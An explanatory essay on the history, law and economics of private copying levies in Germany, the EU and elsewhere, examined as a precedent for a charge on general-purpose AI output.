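# Private copying levies as a precedent for taxing the output of general-purpose AI

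## What a private copying levy is and where it came from

A private copying levy is a legally required charge on devices or media that can copy protected works. It applied to tape recorders in the 1960s, later to blank cassettes and discs, and now, in many countries, to phones and computers. The manufacturer or importer pays the levy and usually recovers it in the shop price. A collecting society, which collects payments on behalf of many rightsholders, divides the money among them. Rightsholders are the owners of copyright or related rights, such as authors, performers, publishers and record producers. In return, people may copy music, films or texts for their own use without asking permission, under what lawyers call the private copying exception.

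West Germany passed the first private copying levy in 1965, and most of Europe followed. *Copyright Levies* (Poort, 2013) explains that legislators allowed home copying and attached a payment to it because strictly enforcing copyright against people copying at home would cost too much and intrude too far on their privacy. West Germany took fifteen years to arrive at this solution. The levy is a natural precedent to examine for a charge on AI because it applies to a technology with many uses, some of which may cost other people income. This holds whether the money from an AI charge would go to creators, displaced workers, people harmed by AI or safety research.

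### The tape recorder comes home

Consumer tape recorders reached German shops in the early 1950s. Makers gave them separate inputs for a radio and a record player, and the electronics firm Grundig advertised its Reporter model as ideal for taping favourite tunes from the radio. Until then, only broadcasters and record companies had made recordings, and the German music collecting society GEMA could find and license them. Now anyone with a recorder could build up a music library and stop buying records. Erich Schulze, who ran GEMA, saw the problem at once, and in 1950 he proposed that every owner of a recorder pay GEMA a flat fee for permission to tape. The legal scholar Bernt Hugenholtz recounts this history in a chapter of Sherman and Wiseman (2012), *Copyright and the Challenge of the New*.

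Hardly anyone liked the idea of requiring a licence to own a tape recorder. Critics pointed out that violins and pianos can also be used to infringe copyright, yet nobody needs a licence to own one. Checking on owners would mean watching people in their homes, which one commentator compared with the country's recent wartime past. Others doubted that taping hurt composers at all.

Two manufacturers, AEG and Loewe Opta, agreed to pay GEMA 1% of the production value of each machine, most likely to protect themselves and their customers from lawsuits. This was in effect a voluntary levy. Grundig and others refused to pay. They had a respectable legal argument, because the Copyright Act of 1901 let people make copies for personal use and did not restrict the method.

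GEMA and several record companies sued Grundig and three other makers late in 1952, and the Federal Supreme Court ruled on 18 May 1955. It held that the personal-use rule did not cover taping at home. The legislators of 1901 had wanted to let musicians of small means copy out sheet music by hand, the judges reasoned, and could not have pictured a machine that let anyone make near-perfect recordings in the living room. Authors deserved payment for each use of their work, and where that claim collided with the privacy of the home, the author's claim came first. The makers objected that nobody could enforce such a right. The court replied that "the existence of a right cannot depend upon the degree of its enforceability". (Its reading of the old act was open to argument. The government later pointed out, in papers it laid before the Bundestag, the federal parliament, that the official reasons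 for the act had expressly allowed mechanical copying.)

The court also held the makers responsible, because they sold a machine suited to infringement and advertised it for that purpose. GEMA had wanted each buyer to sign a promise to take out a licence, but the court required only a printed warning.

So GEMA had its right but earned almost nothing from it. By the mid-1960s Germans had bought about three million recorders, but only about 5,000 private owners had taken out GEMA's licence, which cost DM 10 and later DM 12 a year. That is about one licence for every 600 recorders, and an income of at most DM 60,000 a year.

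GEMA then asked the court to make manufacturers require their dealers to supply the name of everyone who bought a recorder, so that GEMA could check on the buyers or offer them a licence. Even a commentator who had sympathised with GEMA in the earlier cases thought this smacked of a police state. In May 1964 the Federal Supreme Court refused, in a decision known as *Personalausweise* ("identity cards"). Article 13 of the German constitution protects the home, and many buyers wanted only to dictate letters or record birdsong. A buyer's name would also have proved little, since owners could resell a recorder or give it away. GEMA would still have needed another way to find out what people recorded at home.

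According to Sherman and Wiseman's volume, the judges hinted that GEMA might ask the manufacturers for a single lump sum if there was no practical way to collect from users. This would not be unusual, since record companies and concert organisers already paid royalties and passed them on in their prices.

### The 1965 statute

The government had meanwhile drafted a new copyright act, and in 1962 it explained to the Bundestag why a ban on home taping could not be enforced. Inspectors from private collecting societies would have to be free to enter every home, look for a recorder, find out what its owner taped and ask to see the licence. Article 13 of the Basic Law ruled that out. Without inspections, offences would come to light only by chance or through informers.

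The government therefore proposed to legalise the copying and give authors a right to payment from the person who made the copy. It considered charging manufacturers but rejected the idea, because a manufacturer copies nothing and only sells a product that people also use for dictation. Charging the copier followed the logic of copyright but did little to help collection, since payments from every household that taped would be no easier to collect than licence fees.

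The German government made another argument in the 1962 papers that remains convincing. It wanted to act before the public grew used to copying for free, because a legislature could hardly take that freedom away afterwards. It conceded that taping had perhaps not yet reduced record sales to any real extent; Germans had bought only about a million recorders by then.

In the text it presented to the Bundestag in 1965, parliament's legal affairs committee kept the permission for home recording but changed who had to pay. Authors could claim payment from the manufacturer of any device suited to home recording, because selling the device created the opportunity to copy. Importers were jointly liable. Only a collecting society could bring the claim, and all rightsholders together could receive no more than 5% of the manufacturer's sales proceeds. As for dictation, the committee thought it unlikely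 that a recorder suitable for taping music would never be used for that.

The act took effect on 1 January 1966, and the levy raised about DM 4 million in its first year, more than sixty times what 5,000 licences could have brought in. The recorder maker Uher challenged it as unequal treatment of manufacturers whose machines people did not use for copying music. The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed the complaint in 1971, reasoning that buyers ultimately bore the cost.

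### Following one payment

The committee assumed that a recorder left the factory at an average price of DM 300. At the 5% ceiling, its maker owed DM 15 and could add that sum to the price, as the government recalled when it proposed a reform to the Bundestag in 1983. The maker paid the ZPÜ, a central agency that GEMA, the record companies and the writers' society VG Wort had set up to collect the levy. The money then went to the societies and on to their members, under rules that have also caused disputes.

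The sale of a recording machine triggered the levy, regardless of what the buyer taped or whether they taped anything. Sales appeared in a company's books, but home copying left no trace outside the house.

By the early 1980s, recorders had become so cheap that domestic makers paid a levy of only about DM 4.60 on an average audio machine. Importers paid about DM 1.50, in part because the societies had trouble finding the imported goods. According to the federal government's report on the reform that followed, *Bericht über die Auswirkungen der Urheberrechtsnovelle 1985* (1989), parliament responded by extending the levy to blank tapes, and the societies could use reports that importers had to file under foreign trade rules.

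Payments in the Netherlands follow much the same chain today. A foundation called Stichting de Thuiskopie, the only body the justice minister has appointed for the task, collects the levy from importers and manufacturers. It then pays organisations that represent composers, performers, film directors, photographers and others.

### Tax, licence fee, damages

The levy resembles a tax because the law imposes it and it ends up in the price of goods such as phones. But the German statute gave authors a private claim against manufacturers, so the money does not pass through the treasury as tax revenue would. The distinction has been less clear in other countries. The first Nordic schemes looked more like public taxes, and Norway came to pay its rightsholders out of the state budget. Australia introduced a tape levy in the late 1980s, and its High Court struck it down in 1993 as an unconstitutional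 tax. A court could likewise treat a charge on AI as a tax even if the legislation calls it a levy.

A licence fee, such as GEMA's DM 10, buys permission from an owner who may refuse or demand more. Under a levy, the law has already given permission, and the author keeps only the right to payment. The German government thought in 1962 that authors lost little by giving up the power to refuse, because they had said they would allow taping for money anyway. If the price of a download already includes the right to make copies, a levy on those copies may charge the listener twice. EU law acknowledges this risk, and *The Levy Runs Dry* (Poort and Quintais, 2013) treats it as a growing weakness of the system.

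Under the 1965 text, an infringer owed damages only for acting intentionally or negligently. The levy, by contrast, is based on the assumption that the copying is lawful. The company that owes it has copied nothing and need not have been negligent.

### How far it spread

Germany was the only country with a private copying levy for well over a decade. Austria then adopted a close copy of the scheme, and Finland, France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy and others followed during the 1980s and 1990s as cassette recorders became cheap. By 2013, according to Poort, 22 of the 27 EU member states had a levy.

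Common-law countries were more reluctant. A British committee recommended a levy in 1977 and the government backed one in 1986, but it retreated under pressure from tape manufacturers and consumer groups. In 1984 the US Supreme Court decided a case about video recorders, on facts much like Grundig's, and reached the opposite conclusion. It held that taping a television programme to watch later was fair use and that the manufacturer, Sony, was not liable. Hugenholtz notes in Sherman and Wiseman that a single vote would have reversed the result. Congress created a small levy in 1992, mainly for digital tape recorders, which never became popular with consumers. The levy raised €2.3 million in 2011.

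The European Union adopted the German bargain in its 2001 copyright directive. A member state may let people make copies for private, non-commercial purposes on any medium, provided that rightsholders receive "fair compensation", and it may choose how to raise the money. The directive ties the amount to the harm copying causes, whereas the German judges of 1955 had spoken of the author's just reward. In principle the person who copies should pay, as Poort and Quintais explain. But collecting a tiny sum from each of millions of users is impractical, so states may charge the firms that supply the equipment, following the same reasoning as in 1964.

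Private copying payments came to €1.06 billion worldwide in 2024, the great majority of it in Europe, according to *New Private Copying Global Study highlights the continued importance of private copying* (2026), a press release from CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies. The underlying *Private Copying Global Study 2026* (2026) found a private copying exception in 42 of the 44 European countries it examined. Adjusted for inflation, revenue is roughly what it was between 2007 and 2010. CISAC represents the societies that collect this money and has every reason to stress how little consumers notice it. Its estimates of the yearly cost per person differ slightly (€1.14 to €3.19 in one passage, €2 to €5 in another), but both are small.

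### From tape recorders to AI

Applying this to AI requires a few more terms. A general-purpose model is an AI system that people can use for many tasks, from translation to programming. Its developer trains it by having computers process enormous quantities of text, images or other data, much of it under copyright, and adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Inference is running the trained model to produce an answer or other output. Suppliers measure inference in tokens, which are small units of text or other data (often a word or part of one), and many bill by the token.

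German legislators chose a levy in 1965 because home taping was widespread, hard to trace and too costly to license one household at a time. AI use is also widespread, but the tracing problem is different. Nobody else had a record of what a family taped at home. An AI company can meter every token it sells, but it is hard to establish whose books or songs, among millions, shaped a particular answer. GEMA also could not find the millions of people who owned tape recorders, whereas the companies that train the leading models are few and well known.

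## What the levy compensates, and whether the harm can be measured

EU law ties fair compensation to harm, so the amount depends on what the rightsholder has lost. Poort and Quintais contrast fair compensation with equitable remuneration, which depends on what a use is worth in trade. The two amounts can differ widely, since a family that copies all its albums to play in the car and the kitchen makes heavy use of music but may cause musicians no financial loss.

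### The harm test

The EU's private copying exception, in Article 5(2)(b) of Directive 2001/29, covers only copies that individuals make. When a member state sets the compensation, it must consider whether rightsholders have used technological measures, such as encryption, to restrict copying. Under Article 5(5), no exception may conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice its owner.

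The directive does not define harm. Its preamble calls possible harm a "valuable criterion" for setting the amount of compensation, and says a state may owe rightsholders nothing further if they have already received payment in another form, such as a licence fee, or if the prejudice to them would be minimal. Much of the later argument about levies concerns how many copies fall into these two cases.

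The criterion became a requirement in *Padawan SL v Sociedad General de Autores y Editores de España (SGAE)* (2010), a case in which the Spanish collecting society SGAE claimed the levy from Padawan, a company that sold blank discs and MP3 players. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that states must calculate fair compensation from the harm that the private copying exception causes to authors. It also required a link between the levy on a device and the device's presumed use for private copying, which rules out charging for equipment clearly reserved for other purposes, such as business use. But a collecting society need not prove that a particular private buyer copied anything, because the court presumed that private buyers use all the functions of what they buy. The levy therefore applies even to someone who fills a blank disc with holiday photographs.

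Read literally, the test measures how much worse off authors are with the exception than without it. People copied before the law allowed it and, as Poort points out, they would mostly carry on if the law forbade it again. GEMA's failure to sell licences for home taping suggests the same. On this reading, the exception causes little of the harm, and authors could receive no compensation. The Court has since described the payment more broadly, as compensation for the harm that authors suffer from unauthorised private copies.

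### Pirated copies and streamed copies

That formula comes from *ACI v Thuiskopie* (2014), usually known as ACI Adam, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union excluded a large class of copies from the levy, those made from pirated works. SONT, the Dutch foundation that set the tariff, had included the harm from such copies of music and films. Importers and makers of blank discs challenged this and lost in The Hague in 2008 and on appeal in 2010, but the Dutch Supreme Court referred the question to the Court of Justice.

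The European judges held that the exception covers only copies from a lawful source. A tariff that also counted copies from unlawful sources would make every buyer of a blank disc help pay for other people's piracy. The judges thought it irrelevant that no technical means yet existed to stop such copying. This clearly departs from the reasoning of German legislators in 1965, who legalised home taping largely because they could not prevent it.

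The ruling took effect at once, but SONT had no new way to calculate the levy ready. It temporarily kept the old method, according to IRIS Merlin (2014), a legal news service of the European Audiovisual Observatory, so buyers continued to pay a levy that covered pirated copies after the Court had said it should not.

On 16 April 2026, offline streaming copies became the second class of copies excluded from the levy. A subscriber who saves a playlist for a flight receives an encrypted file that plays only in the streaming service's app. The subscriber cannot move the file, and the service may delete it when the subscription ends. The Dutch foundations had sought a levy for these copies from the computer makers HP and Dell. A district court accepted their claim, but an appeal court rejected it (Golunova, 2026, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the private copying exception*).

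The Court of Justice excluded these files in Case C-496/24, *Stichting de Thuiskopie*, for two reasons, which Wolters Kluwer's *Streaming Without Copying* (2026) sets out. First, letting subscribers reach a work when and where they choose is a communication to the public, a separate right that the private copying exception does not cover. Second, even if the Dutch courts decide that the file is a reproduction, a private copy must be one that a person makes, or has someone else make, from a source they can lawfully use, and the person must then control that copy. Here the service holds the source, makes the file and keeps it locked. The rightsholder can license the use, charge for it and block it, and so does not suffer the kind of harm the levy compensates.

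The judges based their decision on whether users controlled their copies, not on payment. Licence fees may well depend partly on how often subscribers play the saved files, but the judges treated that as an ordinary commercial matter between the owner and the service. Where users do control their copies, the owner's permission has no legal effect and only fair compensation matters. This leaves the problem of double payment for licensed downloads largely unchanged. Poort and Quintais had drawn much the same conclusion from an earlier judgment, *VG Wort v Kyocera*.

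The reasoning may apply beyond streaming. Some television set-top boxes store encrypted recordings, which viewers cannot export and lose when they cancel their subscription. Several countries charge a levy on these boxes, and Wolters Kluwer doubts that it can survive. By the same logic, an AI levy would have little to compensate where a publisher licenses its archive to a developer and can refuse access, since the publisher can negotiate a price.

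### When the first buyer pays for the copies

Economists have asked whether lawful private copying harms anyone. In 1985 Stan Liebowitz studied the photocopying of academic journals and found that it had not hurt publishers. Libraries valued a journal more because their readers could copy from it, so publishers could charge libraries more than they charged individuals. Publishers thus earned money from readers who never bought a journal, which economists call indirect appropriability.

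Suppose four people each value an album at €6. If nobody can copy it, the seller charges €6 and takes €24. Now suppose they form two pairs, and each pair buys one album and makes a copy as good as the original. Each pair will pay up to €12, so the seller can double the price, sell half as many albums and still take €24.

Now suppose one of the four listens alone and the other three share. The group would pay up to €18 and the lone listener only €6. A seller who must set one price for everybody can make either two sales at €6 or one sale at €18.

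| Who shares | Price | Albums sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €6 | 4 | €24 |
| Two pairs | €12 | 2 | €24 |
| One alone, three together | €6 | 2 | €12 |
| One alone, three together | €18 | 1 | €18 |

The seller now earns the most by charging €18, which brings in a quarter less than before and leaves the loner without the album. A seller who could charge the group €18 and the loner €6 would recover the full €24. Journal publishers could come close to this because they knew which customers were libraries, but a record shop can't tell which customers will make copies for friends.

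The example also assumes that the friends contribute to the price, or that the buyer values the friends' enjoyment as much as they do. It leaves out the cost of making albums. If each disc costs €1 to produce and home copies cost nothing, the seller's profit is €20 with no sharing, €22 with two pairs, and €17 with the uneven groups. Profit rises with two pairs because listeners make half of the copies themselves.

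Stanley Besen and Sheila Kirby worked out the general case in 1989, and Poort summarises their results. The effect of copying depends largely on whether each further copy costs more than the last, for example because a larger group is harder to organise. If it does, sellers sell fewer originals at a higher price and recover some of the value of the copies. With groups of a fixed size, both sellers and buyers generally gain when copying is cheaper than producing another original. If further copies cost no more than the first, people can obtain them at that cost, so the price of originals falls and sellers lose. Consumers gain, and sellers and consumers together could be better or worse off.

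The second case describes file sharing well, although Besen and Kirby wrote before it existed. Millions of strangers can copy one uploaded album without helping to pay for it, and the seller cannot tell the uploader from any other customer. So the economic argument for compensation is strongest for the copies that ACI Adam excluded from the levy.

Copies that buyers keep for themselves are at the other extreme. If being able to play an album in the car adds €2 to its value for a listener who would otherwise pay €6, the seller can try charging €8. A €2 levy on the blank disc would then make the listener pay for the same copy twice. Poort puts recording a programme to watch later, moving music to another device and making backups in this group, and expects little or no harm from them as long as buyers knew at the time of purchase that they could copy. People who bought CDs in 1985 did not know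 that they would one day be able to copy them to a portable player that held 500 discs, so they did not pay extra for it. Copies for friends and relatives fall between the extremes because the size of the group varies, as in the example.

### Attempts to measure the loss

Countries that set tariffs usually begin by surveying people about how many private copies they made and how many of those they would otherwise have bought. If respondents made 1,000 copies and said they would have bought 100 of them at €6 each, the apparent loss is €600.

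The second question is hard to answer honestly because it is about a purchase that never happened. Even a perfect answer would leave out the effect of copying on demand for the original. If the same people had paid €600 more for their albums because they could copy them, the net loss would be zero. Poort found that surveys in the Netherlands and elsewhere ignored this effect, and that nobody had empirically tested the net effect of private copying on profits. The surveys can show that people copy a great deal, which few dispute, but not whether copying reduces profits.

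António Vitorino (2013), whom the European Commission had appointed to mediate between rightsholders and the electronics industry, proposed measuring harm another way, by the value that consumers attach to the extra copies they make under the exception. Without the exception, he reasoned, rightsholders could have sold licences for those copies, so he described the harm as "lost profit".

Poort objects that consumer value and lost profit are different amounts. If three people value a spare copy at €3, €2 and €1, the total value is €6. A seller with a single price could earn €3 by charging €3, €4 by charging €2, or €3 by charging €1. The seller has therefore lost at most €4, and less if selling the copies costs anything. Under Vitorino's measure, the seller would receive €6, which is 50% more. The measure also charges twice for any value that the seller has already included in the price of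 the original. The underlying comparison with a world without the exception is also doubtful, because most people would still have copied without buying a licence.

Vitorino's reasoning is more careful than the formula. He wrote that counting every copy, without asking what people would have paid for it, could compensate rightsholders more than EU law requires. He also thought copies made within a licensed service caused no harm that called for a levy. Rightsholders' organisations still disliked his main proposals, and argued in a joint *Rightholders’ statement on Mr Vitorino’s recommendations* that only importers and manufacturers would benefit.

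### Britain tries an exception without a levy

The British government accepted the economists' argument. Ian Hargreaves, who reviewed intellectual property law for the government, recommended in 2011 that people should be free to copy what they had bought, because he believed that sellers knew about such copying and had already allowed for it in their prices. Mr Justice Green describes this history in detail in the High Court's *British Academy of Songwriters, Composers And Authors & Ors* (2015).

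Ministers wanted to avoid a levy, which they regarded as an unfair tax on consumers. The directive let them do so only if the harm was minimal, so they drafted a narrow exception. From 1 October 2014, people could copy a work they had lawfully and permanently acquired, for their own private use, including to online storage. They could not make copies for relatives or friends, or copy anything they had borrowed, rented or streamed. In the album example, the exception would cover only the solitary listeners, not the groups.

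Officials then had to show that sellers charged for copying. Their best evidence came from Apple's iTunes store. In 2007 it sold ordinary tracks, which buyers could copy to ten devices, for $0.99, and introduced tracks without copy protection for $1.29, a premium of 30%. But that October, Apple cut the price of unprotected tracks to $0.99. Music companies took this as proof that buyers would not pay for the freedom to copy. Officials replied that a more useful product at the same price should sell in greater numbers, which would also increase revenue.

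The government also commissioned researchers at Sussex University to compare prices under different copying terms. They included software as a control because the exception did not cover it. As the theory predicts, permission for one more copy of software was associated with a price about 1% higher, or 3% in another version of the model. Film bundles cost on average £3.33 more when they included a digital copy, but an extra ordinary disc made no measurable difference to the price.

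Music mattered most to the claimants, and the researchers had prices for 17,272 albums. Downloads came with permission to copy and CDs did not, so the researchers were puzzled that downloads cost no more. Officials thought the researchers had made a mistake. They argued that everyone copies CDs whether or not they have permission, so CD prices must already include the value of copying.

That may be true, but it makes the theory very hard to test. Officials could reconcile it with a higher price, with an unchanged price and more sales, or with no visible difference. A better test would have changed only the permission to copy an album and measured both price and sales. The trade body UK Music commissioned a consumer survey in 2014. Officials thought it appeared to show that people would pay more for music they could copy, though they saw gaps in its method.

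The government said in its final assessment that sellers would recover the value of copying "at least to some extent", but still put the cost to rightsholders at "minimal or zero". Songwriters, musicians and the wider music industry went to court.

The claimants lost most of their arguments. Green accepted that the government could define harm as lost sales, and he did not find the pricing theory irrational. He also dismissed claims that ministers had decided in advance and that the exception was an unlawful subsidy to technology companies, although the government itself estimated their benefit at about £258 million over ten years. But on 19 June 2015 he held that the evidence did not justify the finding of minimal or zero harm, and that the finding would have failed any standard of review.

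The government could have gathered better evidence, added a compensation scheme or repealed the exception. It did not save the regulations, and in July the judge quashed them for the future only, according to IRIS Merlin, which ended British consumers' permission to copy. The musicians who had won the case received no levy, but they regained a right that the government, in its first assessment, had said nobody enforced.

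The burden of proof mattered a great deal because nobody had shown whether copying for one's own use did serious harm. British ministers had to prove the harm was minimal, and failed. Under Padawan, a collecting society can claim a levy without proving that a given buyer made any copies. With evidence this weak, the way a law on AI charges assigns the burden of proof could settle much of the outcome.

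### Reasons for a levy other than harm

Poort discusses other justifications for levies, drawing on earlier work by the legal scholar Martin Kretschmer. The most familiar is the transaction cost of licensing home copies one by one. This is a good reason to let people copy, but whether they should also pay depends on whether copyright already gives authors too little or too much. If it gives them too much, a cheap way to collect more money is not an improvement.

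Kretschmer, whose 2011 study the High Court quotes, thought payment could be appropriate where the permission is much wider, such as permission to share works across digital networks. He called this a statutory licence, meaning permission the law grants in return for a regulated payment. He saw no case for a levy unless it gave consumers clear permissions and someone could explain why the market should not set the terms. Transaction costs would therefore justify payment only for uses that owners cannot practically license themselves, and only at close to what the missing licence would have cost.

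Another justification is that device manufacturers made money from songs they had not paid for. Filling a 32-gigabyte MP3 player with purchased songs would have cost a few thousand euros in 2013, so few people would have bought one if they could not copy music they already had. But toaster makers also make money from other people's bread, and nobody thinks they owe bakers a share. Music sellers benefit from the devices too, since a portable player makes a CD more useful. If the argument holds despite these objections, the levy would be a share of the device's price or profit, in proportion to how much of the device's appeal comes from copied works. That share would be large for an MP3 player and much smaller for a phone.

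The last justification treats the levy openly as a tax to support culture. A song is expensive to make, but one more listener takes nothing away from the others, so a market may produce too few songs. A government could raise money to pay for more of them. Like other taxes, a levy on devices would raise prices and discourage some purchases, and it might slightly weaken the incentive to develop new copying technology. However, Poort cites an argument that the levy could do less damage than a general tax such as VAT.

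On the view that a levy exists to fund culture, nobody needs to measure harm. Parliament decides how much culture it wants to fund, and devices are one of many things it could tax. The money should go where it will lead to new work, and that may not be to the people whose existing work is copied most. Such a charge would fail the Padawan test for fair compensation, so a government would have to defend it as a tax. The same would apply to an AI charge for retraining workers or funding safety research, where the cost of the programme would determine how much to raise.

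## What is charged, at what rate, and who is exempt

A country that collects a levy must decide which products carry it, the rate for each, and which buyers are exempt. EU law leaves most of this to the member states, whose choices differ widely. Around 2012 the levy on a blank CD was less than one cent in the Czech Republic and 35 cents in France.

### From blank tape to phones

The levy base is the item or amount on which a country calculates the charge. West Germany began with the tape recorder and added blank tape twenty years later. Other countries charged for blank cassettes, then CDs and DVDs, and then portable music players. These players suited a levy unusually well. The average player in Canada held 497 tracks in 2006–07, and 96% of them were copies, according to survey evidence in Kretschmer's *Private Copying and Fair Compensation* (2011).

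After that the link to copying became looser. EU countries were charging for USB sticks and hard drives by 2007, and mobile phones and even wireless connections looked like possible next targets, as Martin-Santos and Standeford reported in *EU copyright levies extend to new media as harmonisation lags* (2007). In 2009, Kretschmer counted levies on blank media in 22 EU countries, on MP3 players in 18, on printers in 12 and on personal computers in four. (Printers are on the list because some levies also pay for copies on paper.)

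*The case for copyright levies reform* (2024), by the device makers' trade body DIGITALEUROPE, complains that levies now cover many products that people do not mainly use for copying, such as laptops and game consoles. DIGITALEUROPE has an obvious interest in saying so, but levy revenue has clearly shifted towards multipurpose devices. In France, phones and tablets bring in nearly 80% of the total, according to *Rapport du Gouvernement au Parlement sur la rémunération pour copie privée* (Alaoui, Maréchal and colleagues, 2022), a report by inspectors from the finance and culture ministries.

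Older laws often distinguished between recording machines and blank media. This distinction became awkward once machines had built-in storage. Austria and France treated the hard disk in a video recorder as a blank medium. Austria also charged for memory cards used in music players, but not for other memory cards. These details come from WIPO's *International Survey on Private Copying* (2013), which the UN's intellectual property agency compiled with the Dutch Stichting de Thuiskopie from collecting societies' answers.

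### Per unit, per gigabyte or per euro

A tariff is the published rate of a levy for each type of device or use. It can be a fixed sum per unit, such as the €5 that Germany put on every MP3 player, or a percentage of the sale price, such as Poland's 3%. Many countries vary the fixed sum with storage capacity, because a device with more storage can hold more copies.

A charge set as a percentage of the price shrinks as products get cheaper, even if people copy just as much with them. It is also twice as high on a player that costs twice as much as another, though both may hold the same songs.

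Charging by capacity has the opposite problem, because storage grows so quickly. In Hungary around 2012, the levy on a one-gigabyte player was €4.82. At the same rate per gigabyte, the levy on a 32-gigabyte player would have been about €154, probably more than many buyers would have paid for the player itself. The actual levy was €22.52, or about 70 cents a gigabyte. Slovenia charged three cents a gigabyte for blank media and capped the levy at €16.69, which a disk would reach at about 556 gigabytes. Both countries had in effect conceded that the amount of music people copy doesn't grow in proportion to storage capacity.

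A flat sum per device avoids this arithmetic. The Government of the Netherlands' *What is the private copy levy* lists €3.50 for a phone, a tablet or a computer of any size, €1.40 for a portable player, €0.70 for an e-reader and €0.02 for a blank CD. Flat sums are easy to administer, but the buyer of a basic phone pays the same levy as the buyer of the most expensive one. A charge on AI would require a similar choice between a fixed sum per token and a share of revenue.

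The rates in WIPO's survey show how far countries had drifted apart by 2012:

| Country | Blank data CD | 32 GB music player |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | €0.009 | 1.5% of sale price |
| Germany | €0.062 | €5.00 |
| Latvia | €0.14 | €1.42 |
| Netherlands | €0.14 | no levy |
| Hungary | €0.14 to €0.20 | €22.52 |
| Canada | €0.22 | no levy |
| France | €0.35 | up to €20.00 (rate for 40 GB) |

The French levy on a CD was nearly 39 times the Czech one. Among countries that charged a fixed amount per player, Hungary charged about 16 times as much as Latvia. Percentage charges could be even lower. Romania's 0.5% would come to €1 on a €200 player.

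Kretschmer concluded that differences in harm cannot explain the differences in rates between countries. Copying a song in Budapest does not cost its composer four times as much as copying it in Berlin. Vitorino, the EU mediator, attributed part of the divergence to national cultural policy and differences in income in his *Recommendations resulting from the Mediation on Private Copying and Reprography Levies* (2013). Income is unlikely to explain why the Hungarian rate is so far above the German one.

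The European Commission has tried to bring the systems closer together. It drafted a recommendation in 2006, but French opposition reportedly kept it from being issued. Talks between collecting societies and industry broke down in January 2010, when the technology companies walked out. The West African monetary union went further in 2023, adopting a directive that obliges its eight members to share rules on levy bases and eligible devices, though CISAC reports that only a few have a working scheme.

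### Germany negotiates and France votes

The state set levy rates directly in 21 of the countries WIPO surveyed. In six, collecting societies negotiated them with industry, and in three the negotiations took place in a government-appointed commission.

Germany changed from statutory rates to negotiated ones on 1 January 2008. ZPÜ, the central agency that collects the levy, must first negotiate with the associations of manufacturers and importers. If the talks fail, it commissions market research and publishes its own tariff, which the industry can dispute before an arbitration board and in court. The tariff must reflect how much people actually use a device for private copying, how much it can store and whether users can rewrite the storage. It must also be in proportion to the price of the product and must not impair the manufacturers' business.

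These criteria are sensible, but they left the parties much to dispute. For 2011, ZPÜ published a tariff of €36 for a touchscreen phone with at least eight gigabytes of storage, more than ten times the Dutch rate above. By then ZPÜ was in litigation over every type of media and equipment. Copying in Germany surely did not fall as sharply as levy revenue, which dropped from €243.8 million in 2010 to €30.3 million in 2011. Revenue from computers alone fell from €229 million to €3.5 million.

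GVL, the German society for performers and record producers, announced that ZPÜ and the industry association Bitkom had agreed on rates for phones and tablets after several years of negotiations. Germany collected €307 million in 2020 and €221 million in 2021, after the two sides renegotiated the rates.

In France a commission sets the tariffs. Rightsholders have half the seats, and manufacturers and consumers have a quarter each. The commission pays for surveys that ask people what they copy and on which devices. It then puts a value on those copies to calculate a theoretical levy for each type of device, and its members negotiate a discount on that levy.

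Alaoui and colleagues found faults at every stage. The surveys broadly met statistical standards, but the commission ran them too rarely and questioned too few people. The questionnaires were so long that some answers were unusable. The commission had not updated its method of valuing copies since 2012, and some of its assumptions no longer matched how people obtained music and films. These assumptions produced theoretical levies so high that the members had to agree on large discounts unrelated to the earlier calculations. When discounts are this large, the surveys do little more than set a starting point for negotiation.

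The inspectors wanted each survey to cover at least 1,200 people, every tariff to be based on data less than three years old, and the results to be published. They also suggested a separate study of children under fifteen. The commission itself was harder to fix. Some members thought it favoured rightsholders, and the government could find only three consumer associations willing to fill the six places reserved for them, so each took two seats. The inspectors considered having an independent regulator set the tariffs, such as ARCOM, which oversees French broadcasting and online media. They thought a regulator would be more impartial but expected rightsholders to distrust it.

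France generally charges higher rates than Germany, but on a narrower range of products. Germany's levy covers computers, which France's did not in 2022. French revenue has also been steadier, rising by 60% between 2010 and 2016 and then staying at around €300 million a year. For anyone who needs a predictable income, a commission that can outvote the companies that pay is better than a tariff set by one side and disputed in court, though it has not produced a better measurement of harm.

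Delay hurts both sides. Manufacturers don't know how much levy to include in their prices and may later receive a bill for devices they have already sold. Vitorino proposed that countries decide within one month of a product's launch whether to impose a levy on it, set a provisional rate within three months and set a final one within six. The German phone negotiations suggest that these deadlines were optimistic.

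### Laws that name a machine

The Audio Home Recording Act, which created the American levy in 1992, covers only certain audio recording technologies. The levy on recording devices was 2% of the transfer price, which is what the maker or importer charges for them. Americans then switched to computers and phones, which the act does not cover. The levy raised about €1.5 million in 2010, less than half a cent per inhabitant, while France collected €2.99 per inhabitant.

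Canada's scheme began with blank audio media and has changed little since. Courts have limited how far it can extend to devices with built-in storage, and by 2026 it covered only recordable CDs, according to SOCAN Magazine's *CISAC report private copying still generates income for music creators*. The Canadian survey that found so many copied tracks on portable players also estimated that people made 1.63 billion copies of tracks in a year, about half of them on digital recorders. So a large part of the copying had already moved to equipment outside the levy.

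In Japan, too, the law ties the levy to particular technologies, and revenue has fallen sharply. It was about €19 million in 2010. CISAC, a lobby whose members would benefit, estimates that Japan could raise €212.7 million a year by charging about €4.28 for each smartphone or tablet and €4.86 for each computer. The estimate doesn't show that Japanese rightsholders lose that much, but it gives an idea of how much of the market the existing levy doesn't cover.

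Austria's accounts show that a levy's base can shrink quickly. Between 2009 and 2011, annual revenue from blank data CDs fell from €3.6 million to about €1.9 million, and revenue from DVDs fell from €4.4 million to €2.8 million. Revenue from USB sticks tripled, but only to €475,000, so the total fell by a third.

An AI levy on chatbot subscriptions would carry the same risk. If people came to use AI mainly through their phones' operating systems or their employers' software, the levy would not cover that use.

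### Charging for anything that can store a song

A levy's base can be defined by what a device can do. In *Padawan*, the Court of Justice held that a device's ability to make copies was enough to justify a levy, provided the device was available to private users. Vitorino took this to mean that countries could charge a levy on any medium or device technically capable of copying, but did not have to charge it on all of them.

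In 2009 Austria's supreme court had taken a narrower view and cancelled the levy on personal computers, because it thought compensation was due only for equipment designed for copying. The Austrian collecting society later told WIPO that people were storing many more private copies on computer hard disks than before. Disk capacity had grown even faster, so copies remained a minor use of the disk. If the levy applied only to equipment used mainly for copying, a computer could therefore be exempt even as its owner made more copies.

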